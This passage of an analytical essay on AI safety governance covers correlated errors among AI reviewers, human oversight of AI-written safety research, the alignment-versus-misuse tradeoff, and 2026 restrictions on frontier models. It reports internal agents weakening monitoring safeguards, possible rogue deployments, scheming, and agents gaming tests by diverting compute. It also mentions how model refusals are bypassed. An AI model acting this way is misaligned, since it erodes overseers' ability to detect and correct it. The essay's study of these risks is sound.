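A Claude model judged these comparisons after seeing how each session ended. This is a reasonable way to grade thousands of small decisions cheaply. But if the judge applies the same mistaken standards for good research as the other models, it will reward work that meets those standards, and a rising score will partly reflect agreement between models.

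People tend to judge results they cannot verify by how convincing those results look. The gap Christiano describes between measured goals and real ones then applies to safety too. Developers may reward AI for reports that reassure them, even if no one intends this and the AI is not seeking power.

People can also lose the ability to check because there is too much to read. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that this overstates the gain in productivity, but the code still needs review, and engineers who spend the same hours reviewing can give each line only an eighth of the attention. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change. According to the company's analysis, this reviewer would have caught about a third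 of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer is useful, but it would have missed the other two thirds as well.

Internal agents may already be able to exploit weak checks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes tests of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. Outside testing later found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its internal agents, and the developer then extended that monitoring. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A developer that lets agents work on its monitoring systems therefore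 needs some checks that those agents cannot edit.

### Errors shared by many copies

A company can run thousands of copies of one model and have them check one another. But the copies would share the same blind spots, as would two warning systems that rely on the same AI model.

Suppose a model never recognises 5% of serious flaws and misses 10% of the rest at random. One copy then misses 14.5% of all flaws, two copies together miss about 6%, and ten or more miss about 5%. If a human reviewer joins the ten copies and catches only half of the flaws the model never recognises, the share that escapes falls to 2.5%. Adding one mediocre reviewer who makes different mistakes therefore helps more than adding any number of extra copies.

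If a thousand copies of one model review a result and share a blind spot, researchers may not notice it, because that much agreement looks like overwhelming evidence. Human scientists share errors too, and whole fields have sometimes accepted a false result for years. But scientists have rivals, different training and reasons to disagree, whereas copies of one model have nearly everything in common.

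The model may also pass the blind spot to its successor by helping to train it or by deciding which examples of bad behaviour to correct. Anthropic acknowledges that rare misalignment in current models could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. It also thinks future models might be aligned enough to find solutions that people have missed, and says it may not be possible to build the tools needed to tell which is happening.

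Using another company's model as a reviewer should help, though the two models might make some of the same errors if they were trained on similar text. A developer can measure the overlap by planting many kinds of flaws and comparing which ones each model misses. This only covers flaws that somebody thought to plant, so it gives a minimum estimate of what both models miss.

### Keeping people able to judge the work

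Safety teams need staff who can tell good alignment research from bad, and who could continue some of it without AI. Doctors and students have done worse without AI after getting used to it, and the same may happen to researchers. *When AI builds itself* quotes an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

A safety team could plant errors in AI-written results every year to see whether its reviewers were getting slower at finding them or missing more of them. Regulators could test overseers under the EU's AI Act in the same way. The team could also reserve some projects for people working without AI, especially new staff.

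OpenAI is adding people to safety research rather than replacing them with AI. By its count, the weeks of work spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, transfers from other teams and a security incident in July. The count is a rough proxy for effort and doesn't measure how much time people spent judging AI's results.

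Independent replication is a further check. The agents' project cost $18,000, so a university could afford to repeat it with another company's model, or partly by hand. But outsiders would struggle to discover problems like the method's trouble with full-sized models, because only the developer has those models. Public money for replication would therefore achieve more if developers had to give some researchers access to their strongest systems.

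In May, METR (2026) used its access to Anthropic to review the company's February case about the risks of automated research, and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. The company had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR found too small and too coarse to show much about overall risk. These were human errors, so outside evaluators can also correct the people who decide how far to trust AI.

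Their independence has limits. METR took no payment for the later assessment, but Anthropic decided what it could see and publish. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing. A regulator with its own right to see the full report would solve much of this problem without exposing trade secrets to competitors.

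### Conditions for handing over more

Stix and colleagues propose that developers test a model for *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, before using it internally. They especially worry that a company could unknowingly put a scheming system in charge of its research or use it to replace safety staff. They also propose that developers set rules on who may use each model and for what, create a board to oversee these decisions, and share test results with the relevant government agencies before internal use begins. Governments and developers would prepare emergency plans together in case the other measures failed.

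OpenAI has proposed that developers publish indicators of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI. These indicators would warn outsiders if development were accelerating. But neither they nor Anthropic's threshold measures whether people can still detect bad safety research. A company could need to hand less work to AI long before its progress doubled in speed.

Conditions could follow what people are able to check, which differs by type of work.

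| Work | How people can check it | When to delegate more |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with a fixed score | Repeat them on unseen data | Results hold up when outsiders repeat them |
| Searching for flaws in models and monitors | Try each reported flaw | People and other models keep searching too |
| Reviewing AI-written research | Plant known errors | The reviewer catches errors that people and other models miss |
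| Deciding whether a new model is safe to use | No direct test | People keep the decision and can explain it without the model |

A developer should be able to withdraw each type of work from AI systems as well as extend it. It could publish in advance what would lead it to withdraw work, such as a drop in the share of planted errors that staff catch, or any evidence that a model had tampered with its own evaluation. Otherwise, commercial pressure may lead it to explain away each warning.

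As with nuclear warning systems, the people who make the final decision need at least one source of evidence that does not depend on the model. A developer could meet this need with a small outside team that runs its own tests, as long as the team's objections could delay the model.

### Whether people will be too slow

The main reply is that all this checking suits a slower pace of research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even measuring the change is becoming difficult.

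METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models in early November, 16 weeks later. At double the earlier pace, that delay allows as much progress as seven months did before. A review this late can show whether a company reasons well about risk, but it cannot stop a dangerous model from doing months of research.

Companies would also have a growing incentive to remove human review. If review takes a fifth of a project's time, AI that did everything else instantly would make the project only five times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from cutting review.

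People can detect widespread bad work by an AI by reading a small random sample of it. If 1% of the AI's results contain a serious flaw that a reviewer would recognise, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed result, whether the AI has produced ten thousand results or ten million. If reviewers recognise only half of the flaws, they need to check about 600. Random sampling would probably miss an AI that sabotaged one crucial result, so people would also have to examine the few results that a major safety decision depended on.

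If safety researchers refused to use AI while developers kept using it to make models more capable, safety would fall further behind. It may fall further behind even if both use AI, because AI is best at tasks with a clear score, and capability research has more of them. A safety team could reduce this disadvantage by using AI heavily to run experiments and search for flaws, which would leave its people more time for the results that nobody can score.

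Where people cannot keep up with checking AI systems' safety research, development could wait for them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A common rule could require each developer to finish checking one generation's safety research before that generation helps to train the next. The speed of human review would then limit every developer equally, and each would have a commercial reason to train more reviewers.

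## When better alignment raises other risks

If safety research succeeds, AI systems will more reliably do what their developers and users intend. That should make an AI takeover less likely, but it could also worsen structural risk. An obedient system serves whoever controls it, and that may be someone who wants power over everyone else. People also hand more work to systems they consider safe, so successful safety research could make society more dependent on AI. A funder who ignores these effects will overestimate how much alignment research reduces total risk, though neither effect is a reason to prefer misaligned AI.

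### The alignment dilemma

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung examine how obedient AI could help people seize power. They start from an apparent dilemma about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in virtually every cognitive ability.

AGI seems to threaten catastrophe whether or not it is aligned. A misaligned AGI has a reason to disempower the people who might stop it, because power and resources help with almost any goal. If AGI is aligned, its operators can direct abilities greater than those of everyone else combined. A group with sole control could make itself a permanent dictatorship, and if many groups had access, any of them could try to do the same.

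Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider an objection to each half of this argument. A misaligned system might not want extreme power if a moderate amount served its goals nearly as well. It might also have no overall goal, only habits that apply in particular situations. They answer that many goals are open-ended, so more power keeps helping, and that a system able to do all intellectual work would almost certainly be able to plan. But they accept that a misaligned system with limited goals may be less dangerous than people often assume.

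The other half comes from the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argued that fully aligned AGI will by definition do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the *alignment target*, the group whose goals the AI should share. If the target included everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be no outsiders whose interests the AI could ignore. Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might not seek to take over but still be too unreliable to carry out a coup. Or it might pose both dangers, if it remained likely to attempt a takeover but was obedient enough to help with a single devastating attack.

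It also matters whether alignment lasts. Under *static* alignment, a system shares people's goals now but does not adjust when those goals change, whereas under *dynamic* alignment it does. A would-be dictator needs dynamic alignment, because a long plan requires new instructions. Static alignment makes such plans harder, but it can become misalignment as people change their minds.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore describe a tradeoff in which better alignment, other things being equal, lowers the risk of takeover and raises the risk of misuse. The size of each effect depends on the alignment technique, the alignment target, who has access to the AI and how well institutions constrain those people.

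### Techniques that could aid misuse

Developers align most current models by training them on feedback. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. *Constitutional AI* replaces the human raters with an AI model. *Representation engineering* instead changes a model's internal activity directly, for example by strengthening the patterns associated with honesty.

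Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think all three alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, because each is a general tool for steering a model. A developer who can use a technique to make a model more honest can also use it to make the model less honest or more inclined to seek power. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* acknowledges that its method also makes harmful systems easier to train.

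Training a model to be helpful also makes it more useful to people who want to cause harm. Companies try to prevent this by training it to refuse dangerous requests as well, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove the refusals. Anyone who can use a model can try such prompts, but retraining it requires more access, and changing its internal activity requires a copy of the model, which often only the developer has. Developers are therefore best placed to misuse alignment techniques, and a government could force them to do so.

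An AGI determined to resist misuse would probably be good at it. But safety researchers want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it and change its goals, and anyone who can change its goals can choose bad ones. Customers may not want an assistant that refuses their requests either.

The argument is plausible, but it covers only a few techniques and relies more on reasoning than on measurement. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call it speculative, and they do not recommend giving up on alignment. The worked example originally left out power concentration, but adding it shows roughly how large the effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of better alignment. Halving m, the chance of a takeover attempt, lowered total risk from 17.8% to 14.4%. That gain would disappear if more obedient AI also let a small group seize lasting power in 4% of the futures that would otherwise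 have gone well, though nobody has measured the real figure.

### Governance that lowers both risks

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term *uniform improvements* for measures that reduce the risk of takeover without increasing misuse, or reduce misuse without increasing the risk of takeover. Their examples include easing the race between developers, outside risk assessments before release, clearer liability for harm, and rules that make sellers of computing power check who their customers are. If one of these measures works well against takeover, that is no particular reason to expect it to encourage misuse.

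They also think social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden takeover. Once a powerful enough system is trying to seize control, laws may do little to stop it. But people who plan to misuse AI need access, money and helpers, and others can watch for them.

There are exceptions. Public funding for alignment research brings the same tradeoff, and publishing a model so that anyone can copy it may spread power but also help people misuse it. Regulation can also concentrate power, as with the proposed American authority to halt AI products. A measure that creates a powerful regulator therefore shouldn't be called "uniform" unless courts and legislators can restrain that regulator.

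### What road safety suggests about safer AI

*Risk compensation* means taking more risks because something makes them less dangerous. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) trace the idea to Lave and Weber (1970). They give examples outside driving, such as adults who pay less attention to infants in bath seats designed to prevent drowning.

The best-known study concerns American car safety rules of the 1960s. These required seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windscreens and energy-absorbing steering columns, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The economist Sam Peltzman found that total deaths did not fall. His *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) concluded that the evidence broadly fitted some increase in risk-taking by drivers. He thought more deaths among people outside the cars had cancelled the benefit to those inside.

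Others doubted that drivers had cancelled the whole benefit. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several studies in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers took some extra risks, but that the direct benefits of the safety devices were far larger.

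Racing drivers seem to respond more strongly. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The estimated response was larger when based only on changes in the chance of dying in an accident. If organisations behave similarly, measures that limit the damage from AI failures, such as a good fallback, might encourage more delegation to AI than measures that make failures rarer.

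Like racing drivers, AI companies can gain by turning extra safety into speed. A bank that replaces its loan officers with AI also bears only a tiny part of the harm if society becomes unable to manage without AI, whereas a careless motorist may die in the resulting crash. Both differences from ordinary driving suggest that extra safety would increase risk-taking more with AI than on the roads, but they don't show how much more.

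### How people respond to AI they trust

There is reasonable evidence that trust leads people to delegate. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that people rely more on AI they judge to be accurate, especially when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) measured participants' trust in an AI system's answers and how much they intended to delegate to it. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). Participants who saw the AI's output as a graph they could inspect also intended to delegate more, but there was no clear sign that the graph helped them match delegation to trust. A reassuring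 explanation might therefore increase use without improving oversight. The finding about graphs was exploratory, and people may not delegate in practice as they say they would.

Reliable AI can also make staff less attentive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a model by Susan Athey and colleagues in which workers put less effort into gathering information when AI makes most of the decisions. A company may then benefit from leaving decisions to people, or even from spending less on making its AI reliable. Tomašev and colleagues add that on high-stakes tasks, monitoring AI closely can cost more than employing a person. Better alignment would reduce the need for monitoring, which would weaken this reason to employ people.

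These studies concern trust in AI, which can rise without any improvement in alignment, so they don't show whether better alignment makes real organisations permanently more dependent on AI, or by how much. A more useful study would follow hospitals or banks as they moved to a more reliable model, recording which tasks they handed over and whether staff could still do those tasks a year later.

### What economic models add

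Developers may respond to better safety research by moving faster. In Gan's model of racing companies, this cancels part of the gain in safety. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 66%, compared with 63% if the companies kept their pace.

The size of the real effect is unknown because nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

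Money intended for safety can also speed up development. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of disaster depends on market size. A grant for a developer's safety team might therefore improve safety less than its donor hopes if the company moves its own money from safety to speed.

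Competition among businesses that buy AI can encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. Bad advice from the chatbot costs the agencies money, so they pay for safety training. Competition leads the agencies to invest more than would maximise their industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit.

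In Tsoy's model, safety investment also lowers the cost of using AI, so the companies produce more and therefore use AI more. Strict safety standards instead reduce profits and might slow adoption. Slower adoption could be an advantage for anyone worried about dependence, but the model covers everyday errors and leaves out dependence and catastrophic risks.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies whether prices can restrain AI that misbehaves. In the model, companies give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert part of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the real problem. When agents divert more, companies need fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful AI work then earns more profit, and because the agents care partly about profit, they have a reason to divert less. But diversion also makes an economy-wide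 loss more likely. Such a loss would hurt profits more than it would hurt the agents' test scores, so the prospect of it weakens their reason to divert less.

The same mechanism reduces the benefit of better checking. If every company checks its agents more, the agents do more useful work and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the improvement. So extra checking may not make people better off if companies keep the same amount of AI, but moving a little money from AI capacity to checking does.

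Pinter's results also show that AI can behave better while wages fall. When the share of tasks that need people drops from 65% to 55% and the amount of AI stays the same, the share of capacity that agents divert falls from 11.4% to 6.6%. Output rises by about 5%, but wages fall by about 11%. A regulator who tracked only misbehaviour would see an improvement and miss the fall in wages. These numbers are illustrative. For realistic values, Pinter asked four AI models for estimates, which are no substitute for data from companies.

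### The worked example with more delegation

The gain from halving m assumes that s, the chance of deep dependence, stays at 50%. If people instead respond to better alignment by delegating more, and s rises to 70%, the result depends on d₁, the chance that a deeply dependent society permanently loses its influence without a successful takeover.

| Value of d₁ | Total risk at the start | m halved, s still 50% | m halved, s rises to 70% | Value of s that cancels the gain |
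|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (sceptic) | 9.8% | 5.9% | 6.7% | None |
| 20% (base example) | 17.8% | 14.4% | 18.5% | About 66% |
| 90% (pessimist) | 48.6% | 47.3% | 64.6% | About 51% |

In the base example, the extra dependence more than cancels the gain, so society ends up slightly worse off. For the sceptic about gradual disempowerment, alignment remains worthwhile however much people delegate, because even if deep dependence became certain, the sceptic's total risk would be 7.9%, below where it started. The pessimist should worry about almost any increase in dependence.

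Even if alignment succeeded completely and takeover attempts never happened, a rise in s to about 88% would cancel the whole gain in the base example. The result is worse when a product only seems safer. If s rises to 70% while m stays at 20%, total risk increases to 22.5%.

A funder who accepts the base example could support both alignment and measures that limit dependence. If those measures kept s at 55% instead of 70%, halving m would lower total risk to 15.4%, preserving about two thirds of the original gain.

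### The case for handing decisions to aligned AI

These calculations include dependence only as a danger, an assumption Davidson rejects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI could be better than they are in all these respects. Davidson compares leaving important decisions with people to letting a ten-year-old make them, and thinks refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be "a grave mistake". During a pandemic, for example, a government that insisted on planning vaccine deliveries without AI might let thousands of people die to preserve a form of control that didn't benefit them.

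On this view, people have control when decisions turn out as they would have wanted, whether or not they made those decisions. An adviser that understands a law's effects may give voters more control over the result than a legislature that misjudges those effects.

To include this reply in the worked example, we can let alignment lower d₁ as well as m. With m halved and s at 70%, total risk falls below its starting level if d₁ drops from 20% to less than about 19%. If d₁ drops to 10%, total risk falls to 12.0%. Good AI might also prevent disasters that the example leaves out. With d₁ unchanged, the extra dependence leaves total risk only 0.8 percentage points above where it started. Ord estimates that great-power war alone accounts for more than one percentage point of existential risk over a century. If AI advisers could prevent most of that risk, more dependence could be worthwhile.

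The case is strong for AI that is truly well aligned, and Davidson makes it conditional on strong evidence of deep alignment. Today's evidence falls well short, because models in the AISI tests took actions they could themselves recognise as harmful. The case also depends on whose goals the AI shares. Kulveit made this point in reply to Davidson, and Pinter notes that Korinek and Balwit similarly distinguish alignment with an operator from alignment with society.

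| Whose goals the AI shares | Why people might hand over decisions | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its user's | Each person gains a capable and loyal representative | Some users want to harm others, and richer users can run more AI |
| Its developer's | One organisation can correct faults and set limits for every user | A few executives, or a government that coerces them, gain power over everyone |
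| An institution's | Decisions follow the institution's purpose and not an official's whims | The institution may stop serving the public while officials approve what they do not understand |
| People's in general | The AI takes everyone's interests into account | People disagree, so someone has to decide how to combine their views |

Davidson's reply works best in the last case, and it could also work for an institution that courts and voters can still correct. It works poorly for AI that serves only its developer, because better decisions for the developer may be worse for everyone else. If d₁ also counts futures in which a few people hold all the power, this kind of alignment could raise d₁. With m halved, s at 70% and d₁ at 30%, total risk would be 25.1%.

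AI that shares the goals of people in general could also lock in today's moral mistakes if its alignment is static. If its alignment is dynamic, someone must be able to update its goals, and anyone who wants lasting power will try to control that process. People could therefore hand over many decisions but divide the authority to change the AI's goals among several independent bodies. To keep that authority usable, they would also need to be able to judge the AI's work and take decisions back. This arrangement gives up some of the benefit Davidson expects, because human checks are slow and sometimes wrong, but it gives people a chance to recover if they have misjudged whose goals the AI shares.

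### Alignment work with fewer side effects

A funder can ask whether a project makes AI easier to steer towards any goal at all, makes people trust AI more than they should, or makes models more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that safety work can hasten AI risks by improving general abilities, and recommends that researchers report this effect alongside the gain in safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would like papers on alignment techniques to include a short assessment of how people could misuse those techniques.

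Research that exposes a model's failures adds relatively little to this risk. People trust AI less after they see it make mistakes, so publishing the tasks a model fails at could discourage people from delegating to it where that is least safe. However, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI safety also has to include how a model works within a larger system of people and organisations. In a hospital, that would mean counting the model's errors and also testing whether doctors notice them.

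Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour research on *robustness*, which makes a model behave consistently in unfamiliar situations or when given deceptive prompts. Robustness does not give anyone a new way to choose the model's goals, though it could make badly chosen goals harder to correct. They also see promise in *AI control*, which aims to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned. Control does not require anyone to trust the model, but companies might still use it to justify deploying models they would otherwise have avoided.

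Truthfulness helps against both takeover and structural risk. A truthful system would report its own misbehaviour and warn citizens and officials that they were losing influence. It also has drawbacks, because accurate answers help people with harmful aims and a reputation for honesty encourages people to delegate to AI. Customers may prefer reassurance, as in Davidson's strongest scenario, and governments may prefer advice that justifies their plans, which would weaken the commercial case for truthful systems. Research on truthfulness will therefore achieve more if public bodies insist on truthful systems when they buy AI.

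The most direct way to address the danger of obedience is to train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Kulveit and colleagues observed that even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse an order. Automated police would remove that protection unless they could refuse too. The refusal should be narrow. For example, an AI could decline to fire on protesters or help cancel an election without acting against the person who gave the order. An AI that decides for itself which governments are legitimate could also become a danger.

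Since developers can train such refusals away, a promise from the company or the government is not enough. Outside testers would need to examine the copies that the army and police actually use, and repeat the tests after every update.

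## Restricting who may use the strongest models

A model's effects depend on who can use it as well as how its developer trained it. During 2026, AI companies and the US government began to limit who could use the strongest American models, mainly because those models had become so good at attacking computer systems. These limits keep dangerous models in fewer, better guarded places, but they also give a few companies and officials abilities that everyone else lacks.

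### From Mythos Preview to GPT-5.6

Anthropic imposed the first restriction voluntarily. In April, it shared Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, with selected partners instead of releasing it to the public, The Information reported. The partners belong to Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to defend software against attack.

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified test. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with the government.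 The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing.

A week later, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

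Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the department's letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the test, all eight other models it names, some of them much weaker, could write the same code. Anthropic is defending its own product, but outsiders can check this result because most of those models are on sale.

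Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

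OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to limit the release so the government could test the model's security first, and officials approved access "customer by customer", as Quartz (2026) reported. About 20 companies received the model on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

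### Who decided, and what they disclosed

| Restriction | Who decided | Stated grounds | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | The model's hacking ability | Anthropic's announcement |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department | National security | Mostly Anthropic's account |
| GPT-5.6, June | White House offices asked and OpenAI agreed | Security tests before wide release | OpenAI's account and leaked memos |
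| Framework for later models, August | The administration | Advanced cyber capabilities | The June order, but not the framework |

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic uncertainties, such as which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

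Critics from different political camps call the result a licensing system in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the voluntary order had already become mandatory approval. Conner made the same case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He warns that an administration could secretly name its own party a "trusted partner" before an election and exclude the other. He gives no evidence that this has happened and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

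Other commentators doubt the official motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported a suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use of its models. The public evidence can't show whether the decision was careful or vindictive, because officials published no reasons for it.

The legal basis was also weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a "strained fit". The government could instead have added model weights to the list of controlled items, but the category for them was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had withdrawn in May 2025.

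Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. An emergency may leave officials no time to explain a restriction before imposing it, but a law could require them to explain it within days. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a judge would have had time to ask for the evidence.

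### Keeping the strongest models inside the companies

By November the companies were debating a stricter limit. More than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some staff want to keep future models for internal use and others want to stop training new ones. Under one version of the internal-use proposal, outsiders would benefit only through products built for particular fields, such as science or business.

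Keeping a model internal stops criminals from renting it. It does much less to prevent a takeover, because a misaligned model could most easily tamper with its monitors or its successor on the developer's own network. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most alarming incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

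Internal use also hides how far AI has advanced. A company could use an unreleased model for lobbying or market trading without producing a public result that revealed the model's abilities. Legislators who know only the public models may therefore write rules for weaker AI than the companies are using.

### Control and distribution

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, warns that measures against one AI risk can affect others. He places these measures on a line from *control*, such as limiting strong models to trusted users, to *distribution*, such as making those models widely available. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) argues that fear of misuse or of losing control of AI pushes governments towards control, while fear of concentrated power pushes them towards distribution. He rejects both extremes and wants narrow restrictions aimed at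 specific, measurable risks.

One of his scenarios shows how restriction could go wrong. AI takes many jobs and the public turns against it. Fewer data centres get built, so companies save their scarce computing power for the richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a damaging attack, and the US government panics and restricts all new models to the laboratories and national security. China stops publishing its models and starts its own secret programme. Each side hears rumours about the other's progress, until one of them believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first.

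Each step in this story is plausible, but nobody knows how likely the whole chain is. The story is useful mainly because it shows that a restriction can increase structural risk even if it works as intended. The restriction stops terrorists from using new models, but it also removes information that might have reassured a rival.

Whether restriction helps also depends on who gains more from access. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes fixing software cheap and could give a small hospital the round-the-clock security it can't afford to staff. He concedes that attackers may adopt new tools sooner. Giving defenders early access, as Project Glasswing does, is a sensible way to offset that head start, provided small hospitals get access too. The June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive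 tools, including the strongest models where appropriate.

Barak is less sure about biological weapons, where defence may require vaccines and protective equipment as well as software. He sees limits on what models will answer as a way to gain time to build those defences. Such limits should therefore come with a budget for vaccines and equipment, because otherwise the extra time achieves little.

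Barak's argument against internal-only use is less convincing. He reasons that if a model is reliable enough to serve national security or train its successor, its developer should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. But the same premise could equally support the conclusion that the model isn't ready for any of these uses. Barak also acknowledges that some members of the public will try to misuse it. His better point is that failures can go unnoticed in closed settings because fewer people are there to see them. His employer earns money from wide release, though that doesn't make him wrong.

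### Publishing the weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Publishing them is irreversible, and it spreads power further than any other kind of release because no company or government can later cut users off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control once weights are public, and that export controls then work only at certain points.

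In June, for example, Anthropic could comply with the order by switching off its own service. If it had published Fable's weights three days earlier, the order would not have stopped anyone who already had a copy from using the model. That would have been an advantage if the order was unjustified.

Publishing a model is irreversible, so it can be better to wait, as in the two-period example of delegation. A developer could sell access for a year, see how people misuse the model, and then decide whether to publish it. By then, other developers might have published models nearly as strong, so publishing this one would add little danger. It would also add less to the public's power than publishing at the start, since the developer would already have a better model.

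Open weights don't remove every form of dependence either. One person can run a published model on a good computer, but running millions of copies takes data centres and advanced chips, which a few companies control.

American law may limit how far the government can restrict the publication of model weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends that any licensing system include protections for free speech anyway. A government that expects to lose in court may prefer to informally pressure the few companies that keep their weights private, which is harder for judges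 to review.

### One project or several

The most extreme control short of a ban would be to merge a country's leading developers into a single national project. Forethought and others who study concentrated power have debated such a merger. 80,000 Hours accepts the main argument for it, which is that a developer without competitors has no commercial reason to neglect safety. Gan's model of the race gives the same result. A single project would also leave fewer copies of a dangerous model for criminals to steal.

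A simple calculation shows what a single project gives up. Suppose each organisation that holds a model has a 1% chance of having it stolen, and the chance of a holder using it to seize power is 9% divided by the number of holders, because rivals with equally good models can resist. These numbers are invented, and adding the two risks treats theft and a seizure of power as equally bad.

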